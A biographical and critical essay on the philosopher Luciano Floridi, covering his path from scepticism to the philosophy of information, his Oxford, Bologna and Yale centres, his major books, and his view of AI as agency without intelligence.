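# Luciano Floridi: his career from Oxford's philosophy of information to Yale's Digital Ethics Center

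## How did Luciano Floridi come to the philosophy of information?

Luciano Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, is an Italian and British philosopher. He founded and directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University and is also a professor at the University of Bologna. He works on digital ethics, which studies the moral problems that data, algorithms and AI raise, and on the philosophy of information, which studies what information is and applies ideas from information and computing to philosophical problems.

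He came to information fairly late, after a decade spent mostly on logic, ancient scepticism and the theory of knowledge.

### Rome and Warwick

Floridi told Richard Marshall, in *philosophy from the zettabyte*, that his father introduced him to Bertrand Russell's work, and that at seventeen he was choosing between economics, mathematics and philosophy. He chose philosophy because it would let him study anything in the abstract.

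Floridi took his laurea, the Italian university degree, at La Sapienza in Rome in 1988, after a compulsory year in the army. In an interview with Leonardo Caffo, *Intervista a Luciano Floridi* (2011), he named Eugenio Lecaldano and Carlo Cellucci as the professors he graduated with. His thesis was on the debate over realism and anti-realism in the work of the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett. For Dummett, anti-realism is the view that a statement can be true only if someone could in principle recognise it as true, so a mathematical conjecture that could never be proved or refuted has no hidden truth value. Floridi had wanted to write about the problem itself without tying it to an author, but he told Caffo that in Italy at the time you had to study someone, not something. He later made the same complaint about academic philosophy in general.

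He left for the University of Warwick as soon as he could, and in 2011 he still considered this the cleverest thing he had done in his academic life. Susan Haack, a philosopher of logic and knowledge, supervised him there. He had enrolled for a one-year MA, but because of the quality of his thesis, Warwick gave him the two-year MPhil instead in 1989. He received his PhD in 1990. In his doctoral thesis, *The search for knowledge*, he defended an "anti-Aristotelian" account of how knowing begins. Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that all people by nature desire to know. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist whom Floridi named in his subtitle, held that inquiry starts from the discomfort of doubt. The rest of the title, "from desire to defence", fits that contrast. Floridi thought the change of starting point could explain why people never stop looking for knowledge,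 and could help answer doubts about whether their knowledge of the outside world is reliable.

Some biographical entries list Dummett as a second doctoral adviser, which is probably a mistake. According to the University of Oxford's staff profile, *Professor Luciano Floridi*, he worked with Haack as a graduate student and with Dummett afterwards, as a postdoc. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* has the same sentence, but it is hardly independent evidence, since it slips at one point into the first person ("my book") and Floridi evidently supplied the text. The chronology still supports his version, because Dummett taught at Oxford and Floridi arrived there in 1990, the year of his doctorate.

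### Oxford, scepticism and a change of subject

For the first year he combined Oxford with a lectureship at Warwick. From 1990 to 1994 he held a junior research fellowship at Wolfson College, Oxford, which paid him to study whatever he thought important and required nothing in return. Floridi has written that without it he would have had neither the courage nor the time to work on the foundations of the philosophy of information. He spent 1994–95 at the Warburg Institute in London, a centre for the history of ideas, and held a research scholarship at Turin around the same time. Wolfson kept him on as a research fellow until 2001.

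Floridi taught for several Oxford colleges, mostly mathematical logic but also subjects ranging from ancient philosophy to Wittgenstein. According to the author's note in his book *The Internet* (1996), he was lecturing at Jesus College and St Anne's and had studied at Rome and Warwick. Any profile that gives Bari as his undergraduate university has therefore mistaken a later employer for the place he studied.

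Scepticism was the main theme of Floridi's early research. Anyone who offers a theory of what counts as knowledge must already know something to show that the theory is right, but they need the theory to tell whether they know it. Sextus Empiricus, the Greek physician whose writings are the fullest surviving source for ancient scepticism, used this circle (the *diallelus*) against anyone who claimed to have a test of truth. In *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge. Part 1* (1993), Floridi traced the circle through later philosophy. Montaigne had a version of it, as did Descartes's critics, who accused him of using clear ideas to prove that God exists and then using God to guarantee clear ideas. Jakob Friedrich Fries, a German philosopher of the early nineteenth century, turned it into a trilemma in which every justification ends in dogma, an endless regress or an appeal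 to psychology. In the twentieth century, Roderick Chisholm revived it as the "problem of the criterion".

Two books came out of this work. *Scepticism and the Foundation of Epistemology* (1996) addresses the philosophical problem. *Sextus Empiricus: The Recovery and Transmission of Pyrrhonism* (2002) is a history of how Sextus's manuscripts survived and came to be read again. Floridi describes the second as a matter of historical passion. He visited libraries wherever other work took him and once went to a New York auction house that had a manuscript for sale.

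In *The Philosophy of Computing and Information*, a collection of philosophers' answers to five questions, Floridi writes that he was first drawn to computers in the late 1980s. He wanted a way of doing philosophy that kept introspection and verbal intuition under control, and he shared Karl Popper's wish for an "epistemology without the knowing subject", a theory of knowledge that does not start from what happens in someone's mind. Because questions about knowledge, meaning and mind were so hard, he thought it made sense to approach them with more elementary concepts that centuries of speculation had not worn out. He was already working in epistemology and logic, so the step from knowledge to information, and from inference to computation, was almost natural. He adds that he was born a nerd and did not want to spend his life rethinking a dead philosopher's thoughts.

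This account came long after the event, and some of its tidiness may be hindsight. But it fits Floridi's earlier work. He had spent years on the circularity that traps theories of knowledge, which gave him a motive to look for something more basic than knowledge. Dummett may also have helped. In a 1993 book he reported an idea of Gareth Evans, another Oxford philosopher, that information is a cruder and more fundamental concept than knowledge and that one should start from it. Floridi later quoted the passage at length.

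The change of subject also meant a break with analytic philosophy, the tradition of logical rigour and close conceptual analysis in which Haack and Dummett had trained him. Floridi now calls himself an "ex-analytic philosopher". He still admires the rigour, but he told Marshall that analytic philosophers apply so much technical control to minutiae, to "philosophers' problems" that interest nobody outside the profession, while the continental tradition has powerful ideas and too little control over them. He wanted to combine rigour with powerful ideas. For some years no philosophy department seemed interested in a philosophy of information, and at one point in the nineties he nearly gave up because of this.

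In 1995 Floridi founded SWIF, an Italian website for philosophy. It grew into an electronic journal and ran until 2008, publishing reviews and reference material when few philosophers were putting anything online. Rossetti's *SWIF Recensioni* (2005), the May issue of its review series, contains ten reviews of books on subjects from network science to philosophical counselling, and invites readers to reply on a blog. SWIF's contributors also worked on definitions of philosophical terms, and Floridi followed this work with a printed dictionary for students.

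His own writing moved in the same direction. The 1996 article on the Internet begins with an Arthur C. Clarke story in which every telephone in the world rings at once to signal the birth of an artificial mind, then discusses the future of organised knowledge. He published a book in Italian, *Internet: An Epistemological Essay*, in 1997 and an English textbook, *Philosophy and Computing: An Introduction*, in 1999. That year he joined Oxford's computer science department as well as its philosophy faculty. He also founded the Information Ethics Group (IEG), which a mid-2000s AskPhilosophers profile, *Luciano Floridi*, describes as an interdepartmental research group on the philosophy of information.

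### Naming a field

Floridi has given more than one date for the idea of a philosophy of information. In *The Philosophy of Information* (2010), a ten-year retrospective article, he places it in the summer of 1998, when he was sitting on the bank of the Cherwell at Wolfson College and realised that he had been looking for a philosophy grounded in the concept of information. Six months later he gave a talk at King's College London called "Should There Be a Philosophy of Information?". But in a footnote to *What Is the Philosophy of Information?* (2002), the paper that grew out of that talk, he writes that he had been using the name in lectures since 1996.

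The two are consistent if the name came first and the idea of a whole discipline later. But the evidence for 1996 is thin. The only lectures from 1996–97 that he lists in the paper are a series at Bari titled "Epistemology and Information Technology". The King's College talk, which he dates to 19 February 1999, is the first on his list whose reported title contains the new name.

The paper appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy* in January 2002. Floridi defines the philosophy of information there in two parts:

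- It is the critical study of "the conceptual nature and basic principles of information", and this takes in how information behaves, how people use it and the sciences that deal with it.
- It is also the development of methods from information theory and computing, and their application to philosophical problems.

The first part defines the field's subject and the second its methods. Floridi distinguishes the field from information theory, the mathematics of transmitting data, which leaves meaning aside. He also chose "information" over "computation" because, he argues, computation is only one of the things that can happen to information. He compares this to epistemology, which is the philosophy of knowledge and not just of perception.

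Floridi sees a danger in the toolkit. Almost any philosophical question can be rephrased in terms of information, so the new field could expand until it meant the same as philosophy. To guard against this, he asks what it would be like for a thing *not* to be informational. If that question is easy to answer, the informational description was probably only a metaphor. The test is sensible, but the result depends heavily on who applies it, because an enthusiast will take more informational descriptions literally than a sceptic will.

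Much of the paper is about timing. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher of AI, predicted in 1978 that within a few years any philosopher who knew nothing of the main developments in AI would be professionally incompetent. To explain why this did not happen, Floridi borrows from the biologist Gunther Stent. He argues that a discipline is premature if it tries to change more than one of its topics, methods and theories at the same time, because it then breaks too abruptly with the way its wider field has been developing. In his view, philosophy of AI did this. By the end of the century, personal computers and the Internet had changed both society and the sciences, and philosophers had a reason to follow.

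This rests on Floridi's theory of how philosophy renews itself. Successful schools turn into "scholasticism", in which followers tidy up the master's system and talk to one another, until something outside philosophy forces new questions on them. In Floridi's account, theology and the scientific revolution had done this in the past, and information technology was doing it now. Floridi also describes the mind as giving meaning to its surroundings out of dread of meaningless chaos, which echoes the doctoral thesis's view of knowledge as a defence.

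The paper says little about which problems the new philosophers should work on. Floridi had discussed that in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in August 2001, and *La Filosofia dell'informazione e i suoi problemi* (Floridi, 2005) is an Italian version of it. He groups the open problems under analysis, semantics, intelligence, nature and values. The first problem is what information is, and he sets out six competing approaches, beginning with the mathematical theory of communication. He prefers to treat semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. Another problem is how data come to have meaning.

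### Was he the founder?

The Fondazione Luigi Einaudi's *Luciano Floridi* calls him "the founder of the philosophy of information", and similar phrases are common. His own papers are the best place to test the claim, because he readily credits his predecessors in them.

Alan Turing began publishing on computation in the 1930s, and Claude Shannon built the mathematical theory of communication in the 1940s. In 1953 the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published an outline of a theory of *semantic* information, the subject of the first half of Floridi's definition. By 1962 Herbert Simon was describing the computer as a laboratory for epistemology, an idea that matches the second half. Floridi also credits the American philosopher Fred Dretske with having already held that information must be true to count as information. The American Philosophical Association set up a committee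 on computers in 1985, and a conference series on computing and philosophy began the year after. In 1998 Terrell Ward Bynum and James Moor wrote in the introduction to their collection *The Digital Phoenix* that computing was giving philosophy a new paradigm.

Both the topics and the methods existed before 2002. Floridi added a lasting name, a definition that combined the topics and methods, and the claim that the result was a field in its own right that might even become a "first philosophy", the branch on which the others rest. He acknowledges the earlier work in the 2005 paper, where he writes of having recently proposed a name for an area of research that had been growing since Turing. "Founder" is a fair word if it means the person who defined the discipline and gave it a programme, but it is misleading if it suggests that philosophers had not worked on information before him.

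In *Two Approaches to the Philosophy of Information* (2003), Floridi admitted that he had first presented the field in analytic terms, as the clearing up of new conceptual muddles, because that was the common ground among the people working in it. His own practice was more ambitious, and he called it "constructionist". He argued that human beings now make and remake much of the reality they live in, and that they need philosophers to help design its concepts and take responsibility for it, as well as to analyse what already exists. Many people who work on information would accept the analytic description of the field but not the constructionist one.

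### Bari and Hertfordshire

Floridi's next jobs were not at first in the philosophy of information as such. From 2001 to 2006 he held a Markle Foundation fellowship in information policy at Oxford's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy. In 2002 he also became a tenured associate professor of logic at the University of Bari, and for several years he listed both affiliations on his papers. He came to regard the return to Italy as "a colossal error" and resigned, which he believed few Italian philosophers had ever done. He told Caffo that he had taught at Bari until 2007, but the Oxford Internet Institute gives the date as 2008. St Cross College, Oxford, elected him a fellow in 2006, and he kept that fellowship until 2017.

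The University of Hertfordshire gave him a research chair in the philosophy of information, a post no department had offered in the nineties. He also held a UNESCO chair in information and computer ethics, one of the professorships that carry the name of the UN's education and culture agency. Sources differ on the dates of this period. The Oxford Internet Institute gives 2009 to 2014. Other biographies start the research chair in 2008, add the UNESCO chair in 2009 and end both in 2013. *Luciano Floridi had a position (Chair Information and Computer Ethics) at UNESCO*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists 2007 to 2013.

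If the first chair began in 2008 and the second in 2009, that would explain most of the disagreement. He was certainly there by May 2009, when the University of Hertfordshire's job notice *AHRC-funded Postdoctoral Research Fellow* (2009) listed him as the holder of the research chair and the contact for applicants. The publicly funded post was for a philosopher with very strong computing skills, preferably with some knowledge of the philosophy of mind or AI. 2013 is the better date for the end of the period. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford research centre, says he held the UNESCO chair until his new Oxford appointment, and the Internet Institute's own list of positions dates that professorship from May 2013.

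## What did he build at Oxford, Bologna and Yale?

Floridi's new Oxford post was a professorship of philosophy and ethics of information at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department where researchers from many disciplines study what people do online. He held it from May 2013 to July 2023, according to the institute, though some biographies give 2014 as the start. He was also the institute's director of research from April 2014 to December 2016.

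### The Digital Ethics Lab

On 17 May 2017 the Oxford Internet Institute opened the Digital Ethics Lab, with Floridi as its head. The launch notice listed 23 areas of work, from algorithms and e-health to cyber conflict and virtual reality (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017). The lab aimed to find and enhance the benefits of digital innovation, reduce its risks, and ultimately "help design a better information society". Floridi had argued since 2003 that philosophers should help design the concepts people live by, and the lab gave him a staff for that work.

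The notice also promised "translational research". In medicine this means turning laboratory findings into treatments, and here it meant turning ethical analysis into advice that governments and companies could use. Floridi wanted to start early because bad decisions about technology may be hard to reverse, especially once people have lost trust.

A 2021 research brochure from the Oxford Internet Institute describes a group of philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, anthropologists and sociologists. Its senior members included Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of cyber conflict. Doctoral students did much of the work. Two of them, Josh Cowls and Jessica Morley, put together *The 2020 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*.

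The brochure's research topics are much narrower than the launch notice's. They include rules for sharing medical data within Europe, ways of auditing algorithms for bias, and the commercial use of data that dead people leave online. Floridi and Carl Öhman, then a doctoral student at the institute, published a proposal on the last topic in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018. They suggested regulating firms that keep dead users' profiles going or build chatbots from their messages, with rules modelled on the codes that museums follow when they exhibit human remains. They thought firms owed a dead person's data the same dignity that museums owe human remains, even though the person can no longer object.

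Floridi and two colleagues at the institute, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, published a better-known paper in January 2017, four months before the lab opened. Many commentators believed that the EU's recently adopted General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation when a machine made a decision about them, such as refusing them a loan. The three argued that it did not. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. Its binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and they took this to mean a general description of how the system works, with no duty to explain a particular decision afterwards.

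The journalist Oscar Williams (2019) reported in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* that other experts worried about what this would mean for people harmed by contentious decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice read the same words more generously, holding that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a system actually applied to their data to reach a result. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the paper's reading. Policy research is more likely than most philosophy to be contradicted in this way, because a court can settle the question.

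### Who paid for the Oxford work

The university's public statement of funders covers five years of Floridi's own research and does not list the lab's funding separately. The Oxford Internet Institute lists public and academic sources, including the European Commission, a British research council, an Oxford fund and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, where Floridi chaired the data ethics group. It also lists Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, but gives no amounts for any funder.

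Williams found through freedom of information requests that Google had given Oxford at least £17 million over five years, much of it for technical research. Google and DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had also supported the institute's work on the ethics of AI and the auditing of automated decisions. After the January 2017 paper, its three authors received a Google grant for work on that kind of auditing. A spokesperson for the institute said the grant paid for a workshop inside the company. DeepMind later agreed to fund a related project, which Wachter led.

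The Google grant came after the paper, so it is weak evidence that the company bought the paper's conclusion. But Google was now paying researchers who had published on a legal question that affected its business. The institute told Williams that only a small proportion of its money came from companies, but it refused to say how much each Google grant was worth, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lab depended on the grants.

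Floridi's directorship of the lab ended in June 2021, according to the institute's list of positions. Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) still calls him the lab's director. The college, where he was a fellow, may have used an old biography. The institute's list is better evidence because it gives exact months.

### Bologna

By January 2023 Floridi was also professor of sociology of culture and communication in the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna. It was his second Italian professorship, after the one at Bari, which he had deeply regretted. He kept the Bologna post when he left Oxford and now holds it part-time alongside his post at Yale.

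Floridi's chair at Bologna is in sociology, within a law department, which is unusual for a philosopher of information. The title is probably at least partly administrative. The Italian state assigns every professor to a discipline from a fixed national list, which includes "sociologia dei processi culturali e comunicativi". *From Descartes to Deep Learning* (2026), Barbara Rosario's interview with Floridi, gives his title as professor of "Sociology of Cultural and Communication Processes", an almost exact translation. The list explains the wording but not why Bologna appointed him under sociology rather than one of the several philosophy headings, though his writing about how digital technology changes culture suits the field.

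Bologna also has a Centre for Digital Ethics, which Floridi has directed, and the university shares researchers with Yale. The Center for AI Policy's *Emmie Hine* describes one of them, a former software engineer with an Oxford degree who is a research associate at the Yale center and a doctoral candidate in law, science and technology at Bologna and KU Leuven in Belgium. Hine studies how the United States, the EU and China govern AI.

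### Yale

Floridi's move to the United States became public in January 2023. According to *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* (2023), he had accepted an offer to be the founding director of a Digital Ethics Center and a professor in the Cognitive Science Program, starting that autumn. The center would be an academic unit within the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and would not answer to any one department. He wanted it to study the governance, ethical, legal and social implications (GELSI) of digital technologies. The acronym adds governance to ELSI, a term from the Human Genome Project, whose funders set aside money to study the ethics of genetics while the research was under way.

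Floridi had planned to hire a manager and several pre- and postdoctoral researchers after the summer, but he was already advertising full-time research posts on 11 April (Floridi, 2023, *Jobs at Yale*). In its first year, the center had a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. Their first projects were on the ethics and law of brain implants and on how far a state can control its own digital infrastructure.

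The student newspaper also reports that the center aims to find and increase the benefits of digital innovation while reducing its "risks and shortcomings". The Oxford lab's 2017 aim was worded almost identically. Some of the people are the same too. BMJ's *Jessica Morley* lists the co-editor of the Oxford yearbook as a postdoctoral researcher at Yale. In practice, the Yale center continues the Oxford lab, with a more secure place in its university.

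Floridi described his role to the Yale Daily News as that of "the town's dentist", who tells people to floss before it is too late. He added that the treatment is sometimes painful, as when a company has to abandon a whole business strategy or a legislator has to accept that a law is out of date. The comparison describes his aims for the center well, but showing that the center has prevented bad laws and bad products will be much harder than counting cavities.

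Teaching was the most visible part of the center's early work. In the first year, Floridi's weekly workshops covered the method of ethical evaluation and the ethical challenges of AI, and drew people from the law school, computer science, global affairs and Yale College. The center ran them with a security studies group at Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs and with the Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power, named after Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The group's director, Edward Wittenstein, saw uses for Floridi's ideas in thinking about military AI, surveillance and competition between the United States and China. A series of ten 75-minute workshops, again co-sponsored by the Schmidt Program, followed in September 2024, according to Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest*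 (2024).

The center was still growing in 2026. In his message *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*, Floridi invited recent PhDs to apply by 1 March for the chance to do independent research. He signed it as John K. Castle Professor in the Practice of Cognitive Science, the title he still held that autumn.

### A licence for models trained on open code

One paper from the center, for example, starts from a problem with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Some open-source licences allow almost anything, including using the code in a product whose own code stays secret. A "copyleft" licence requires anyone who distributes a program built from the code to release that program's source under the same terms, so that each new version stays as open as the last.

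Generative AI breaks this chain. A company can train a model on copyleft code, which produces a very large file of numbers. It is doubtful that this file counts as a program built from the code, so the company can sell access to the model and keep everything else closed.

In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose a new licence to close the gap. If a programmer publishes code under their Contextual Copyleft AI licence, the copyleft obligation extends to any generative model trained on it. The researchers expect the licence to give programmers more control over their work, encourage open models and discourage "openwashing", where a company calls a model open but withholds much of what others would need to study or rebuild it.

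Shanklin and colleagues evaluate the licence by asking whether it could work under existing copyright law, whether the policy reasons for copyleft in ordinary software carry over to AI, and how the benefits compare with the risks. The main risk is that anyone can take an open model and use it to do harm. The licence cannot easily address this, because an open-source licence, as usually defined, may not forbid particular uses. They therefore recommend it only alongside strong regulation of how people use AI.

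The legal question is probably the hardest of the three. A licence binds only people who need permission, and in the United States a company may not need permission to train a model. In June 2025, a month before the paper appeared, two federal judges in California held that training on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them. If courts treat code the same way, copyright law would not stop a developer from ignoring the licence. The licence is more likely to work in the EU, where copyright holders can opt their work out of commercial data mining. Even there, a company could leave the licensed code out of its training data, and it would lose little unless a lot of valuable code carried the licence.

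Shanklin and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version as *The case for contextual copyleft* in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. It keeps the proposal and the three-part test, but its summary is slightly more modest, describing a new use of the copyleft mechanism where the earlier version had described a "novel licensing mechanism".

### The journal, and working in teams

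Floridi has also edited the journal *Philosophy & Technology* through all these moves. Springer appointed him editor-in-chief of the new journal in 2010, and Dartmouth College's biography, *Luciano Floridi* (2025), still lists him in that role. As editor, he has some say over what counts as good work in the field. He also publishes short editor's letters there, including one on ChatGPT in 2023.

In the papers that defined the philosophy of information, Floridi wrote alone about what information is. The copyleft paper is about whether a particular legal device would work, and he is the last of its five authors. In the sciences, the last name often belongs to the head of the laboratory, and Floridi's position now is much like that. He still writes books by himself, but outsiders can't easily tell which ideas in the joint papers are his.

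The questions also go out of date faster than the 2002 definition of the philosophy of information, which can still be discussed on its merits. A paper on data protection or copyright may need revising after the next court judgment. As a constructionist, Floridi accepts that trade-off. A team of lawyers, programmers and philosophers is also better equipped for such work than he was alone.

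## What do his main books argue, and what does he say about AI?

Most of the books Floridi has written alone belong to one project. He planned it in four volumes and calls it *Principia Philosophiae Informationis*, partly as a joke about Cambridge, which already had three famous *Principia* when Oxford had none. *The Philosophy of Information* (2011) is about what information and knowledge are. *The Ethics of Information* (2013) is about how people should treat a world they can describe as information, and *The Logic of Information* (2019) is about what philosophers do when they answer questions like these. The fourth volume was to deal with politics, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Floridi calls volume 4a, covers part of that subject.

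AI came late in the plan, and his view of it relies on ideas that he had developed for other purposes.

### Levels of abstraction

The most important of these is the method of levels of abstraction, which Floridi took from computer science. A level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses to describe a thing by. In his example, three people discuss a car without saying what it is. Anne, a collector, says it has had only one owner. Ben, who repairs things in his spare time, says the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it holds its market value but spare parts are expensive. Ben's chosen features don't include ownership, so at his level he can say nothing true or false about it.

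The right level of abstraction depends on the purpose, and some questions have no answer until someone states the purpose. Suppose a city turns a hospital into a school and someone asks whether it is still the same building. It is for a taxi driver trying to find it, but not for someone who needs a broken leg treated. Floridi thinks that many old philosophical puzzles, including those about identity, come from asking a question without specifying a level.

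Floridi denies that this is relativism, because some levels serve a given purpose better than others (a price list does not help a mechanic repair an engine), and once people have chosen a level, whether a claim is true depends on the facts.

*The Logic of Information* applies a similar idea to philosophy. Floridi compares philosophers to designers. An architect can meet a brief with more than one house, but some houses would fail to meet it. In the same way, informed and honest people can keep disagreeing about a philosophical question, even though some of their answers are better than others. The book is the fullest statement of the constructionism he announced in 2003.

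### Why information has to be true

In *The Philosophy of Information*, Floridi keeps his earlier definition of semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and true data. Data are well formed when they follow the rules of some language or code. The truth condition is controversial. Most people would call a wrong timetable bad information, but for Floridi it is not information at all, just as a false policeman is not a policeman.

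He also has a technical reason. Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured a statement's content by how much it rules out, so a statement s with probability P(s) has content 1 − P(s). "There will or will not be guests tonight" has probability 1 and therefore content 0, as it should. But "there will and will not be guests tonight" has probability 0 and therefore content 1, which makes a contradiction the most informative kind of statement by this measure.

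Floridi instead measures how far a statement is from the actual situation. He gives each statement a discrepancy ϑ between −1 and 1, which is negative for false statements and positive for true but vague ones, and defines its informativeness as 1 − ϑ². The contradiction has a discrepancy of −1 and the empty truth a discrepancy of 1, so both score 0. If three guests are coming, "there will be three guests" has a discrepancy of 0 and scores 1, the maximum.

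Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, two philosophers of cognitive science, have argued against the truth condition. They say the sciences of mind and computing need a notion of information that can be false, because brains and computers process errors in the same way as truths. Floridi's definition suits the theory of knowledge better. On his account, people know something when they have the information and can explain it by connecting it to other information, so a machine could supply plenty of information without knowing anything.

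### Moral worth for everything

In *The Ethics of Information*, which appeared in Italian in 2026 as *Il nodo etico*, Floridi starts from whoever or whatever an action affects, whereas most moral theories start from the person who acts. Utilitarians had already extended moral concern to animals that can suffer, and environmental philosophers to plants and ecosystems. Floridi extends it to everything that exists. At a suitable level of abstraction, anything is a bundle of information, and he holds that being one gives it at least minimal worth.

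Floridi calls the whole environment of informational things, digital or not, the infosphere. He calls harm to it "entropy", meaning the destruction or corruption of informational things, not entropy in physics. His four rules are to avoid causing entropy, prevent it, remove it, and help informational things and the infosphere flourish. In a 2021 interview, *Colloquy with Luciano Floridi on the anthropological effects of the digital revolution*, he described human beings as one node among many, with no place at the centre.

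The obvious objection is that this spreads moral worth too widely to guide action. Weeding a garden, deleting spam and pulling down a condemned building all destroy informational things. If each of these things has moral worth, almost everything people do wrongs something. Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, objected in 2008 that Floridi had given no convincing argument that everything has intrinsic worth. Brey thought that many lifeless things do deserve respect because of their value to people.

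Floridi replied to his critics that year in *Information ethics: a reappraisal*, and again in the book. He says this worth is minimal and other considerations can override it, so a gardener may pull weeds. At first, it requires only that people give a thing careful and disinterested attention before destroying it.

This makes the theory less absurd, but it still gives little guidance. Hard cases depend on the considerations that override minimal worth, and information ethics provides no way to weigh them. It works better as an attitude than as a method for making decisions. When Floridi gave practical advice on AI in the 2023 book, he organised it around five principles, four of them from medical ethics.

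### The fourth revolution

*The Fourth Revolution* (2014) presents these ideas to general readers. In 1917 Freud listed three blows to human self-importance: Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and Freud himself showed that people are not fully rational or aware of their own minds. Floridi adds a fourth, which he credits to Turing, that humans are no longer the only ones who process information and act on it successfully.

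Floridi thinks machines succeed because people have "enveloped" the world in sensors, data and software, so that simple mechanisms can work in it, and not because the machines have become clever. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates inside a box built for the purpose and needs none of the skills of a person at a sink.

John Searle, an American philosopher who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, reviewed the book harshly in 2014. He thought Floridi believed in thinking machines and held that reality is intrinsically made of information. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi called this "nonsense" and denied holding either view. Floridi uses "informational" to describe things at a chosen level of abstraction, which leaves open what they are in themselves, but he calls things informational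 so often that Searle's reading of his metaphysics is understandable.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi sets out his view of AI most fully in *La differenza fondamentale*, which Mondadori published in November 2025. In Rosario's interview, he said philosophers have long assumed that acting well and on purpose requires some understanding of what one is doing, even if only as much as a sheepdog has. He argued that AI has broken this link. His phone plays chess far better than he does but has "the understanding of my grandmother's coffee pot", and machines translate, diagnose illnesses and check legal documents without understanding any of it.

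He had applied the idea to chatbots in March 2023, in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He argued that language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, not on their meaning, yet can do much of what people do by understanding. In the preface to the new book, which is also in the Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), he predicts that people will come to use "AI" as they now use "HP" (horsepower), without taking the term literally.

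He draws two practical conclusions:

- Responsibility stays with people. A system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, so those who designed, bought and deployed it must answer, however hard it is to work out which of them.
- People are choosing to digitise the world so that it suits AI, and they could choose otherwise. This is enveloping again, but now with a warning attached.

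Whether these systems are even agents is open to dispute. In 2004 Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed three tests for an agent: it interacts with its environment, it can change its state unprompted, and it can change the rules by which it does so. *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles also pass, although a tentacle is not an agent in its own right. Floridi could consistently reply that a tentacle is an agent at some level of abstraction, but that would make it rather easy to qualify as an agent.

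### Against two churches

The thesis is older than ChatGPT. Floridi had sketched it in the 2015 article and used it against Elon Musk's warnings in the Financial Times, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016). On 9 May 2016 he published the best-known version in the magazine Aeon as *Should we be afraid of AI?*

In the Aeon essay he describes two "churches". The "Singularitarians" expect machines that surpass human intelligence and may dominate humanity. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. In the 1960s Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The "AItheists" reply that computers only manipulate symbols, can never think and are therefore nothing to worry about.

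Floridi rejects both. He writes against the Singularitarians that "true AI is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible", since nobody knows how to begin building it. He develops the point in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), arguing that an intelligence explosion "could" happen only in the sense that a teapot could be orbiting the sun, an example he takes from Russell. He adds that fast growth in computing power proves little, because growth curves often flatten, and quotes a spoof from The Economist in which past trends imply that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years.

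Floridi agrees with the AItheists that machines do not think, but he faults them for stopping there, because machines can transform work, politics and people's view of themselves without thinking.

### The apocalypse as a distraction

Floridi has kept to this position through 2026. He told Rosario that enthusiasts and doomsayers are really allies, because both see AI as an intelligence that will surpass people, and said he had made the same point in a February 2020 column. In an interview with Patricia Fernández de Lis, published in Portuguese by Instituto Humanitas Unisinos as *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he described the theory of an AI apocalypse as the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

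But he does think people should be afraid of some things. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati"* (2026), he called AI an extremely powerful tool and said the real fears are who controls what, the data and the environmental impact. Still, he told Fontevecchia (2026) that people should not try to stop AI but adopt it intelligently and critically.

The opening chapter of *La differenza fondamentale* covers the risks he sees in AI. Systems that learn from biased data give biased results, as when face recognition misidentifies some groups more than others. Data centres use huge amounts of electricity, and making the hardware takes water and rare earths. In Ukraine and Gaza, AI has cut the time for some military decisions to seconds, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. He also warns of "hyperpersuasion", the use of personal data to steer what each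 individual believes and chooses.

He is just as sceptical that AI will cause mass job losses. He told Rosario that Amazon's cuts of about 30,000 corporate jobs came to roughly 10% of its office staff but under 2% of its whole workforce. The company has since said that AI was not the reason for most of the cuts. He expects the skills that jobs require to change more than the number of jobs.

His claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from these problems is empirical, and he offers little evidence for it. He points out that the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member, had plenty to do on bias, accountability and data even without the problem of a rogue superintelligence. That shows the ordinary problems are serious, but it also suggests that talk of superintelligence did not keep the group from working on them.

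### What could prove him wrong?

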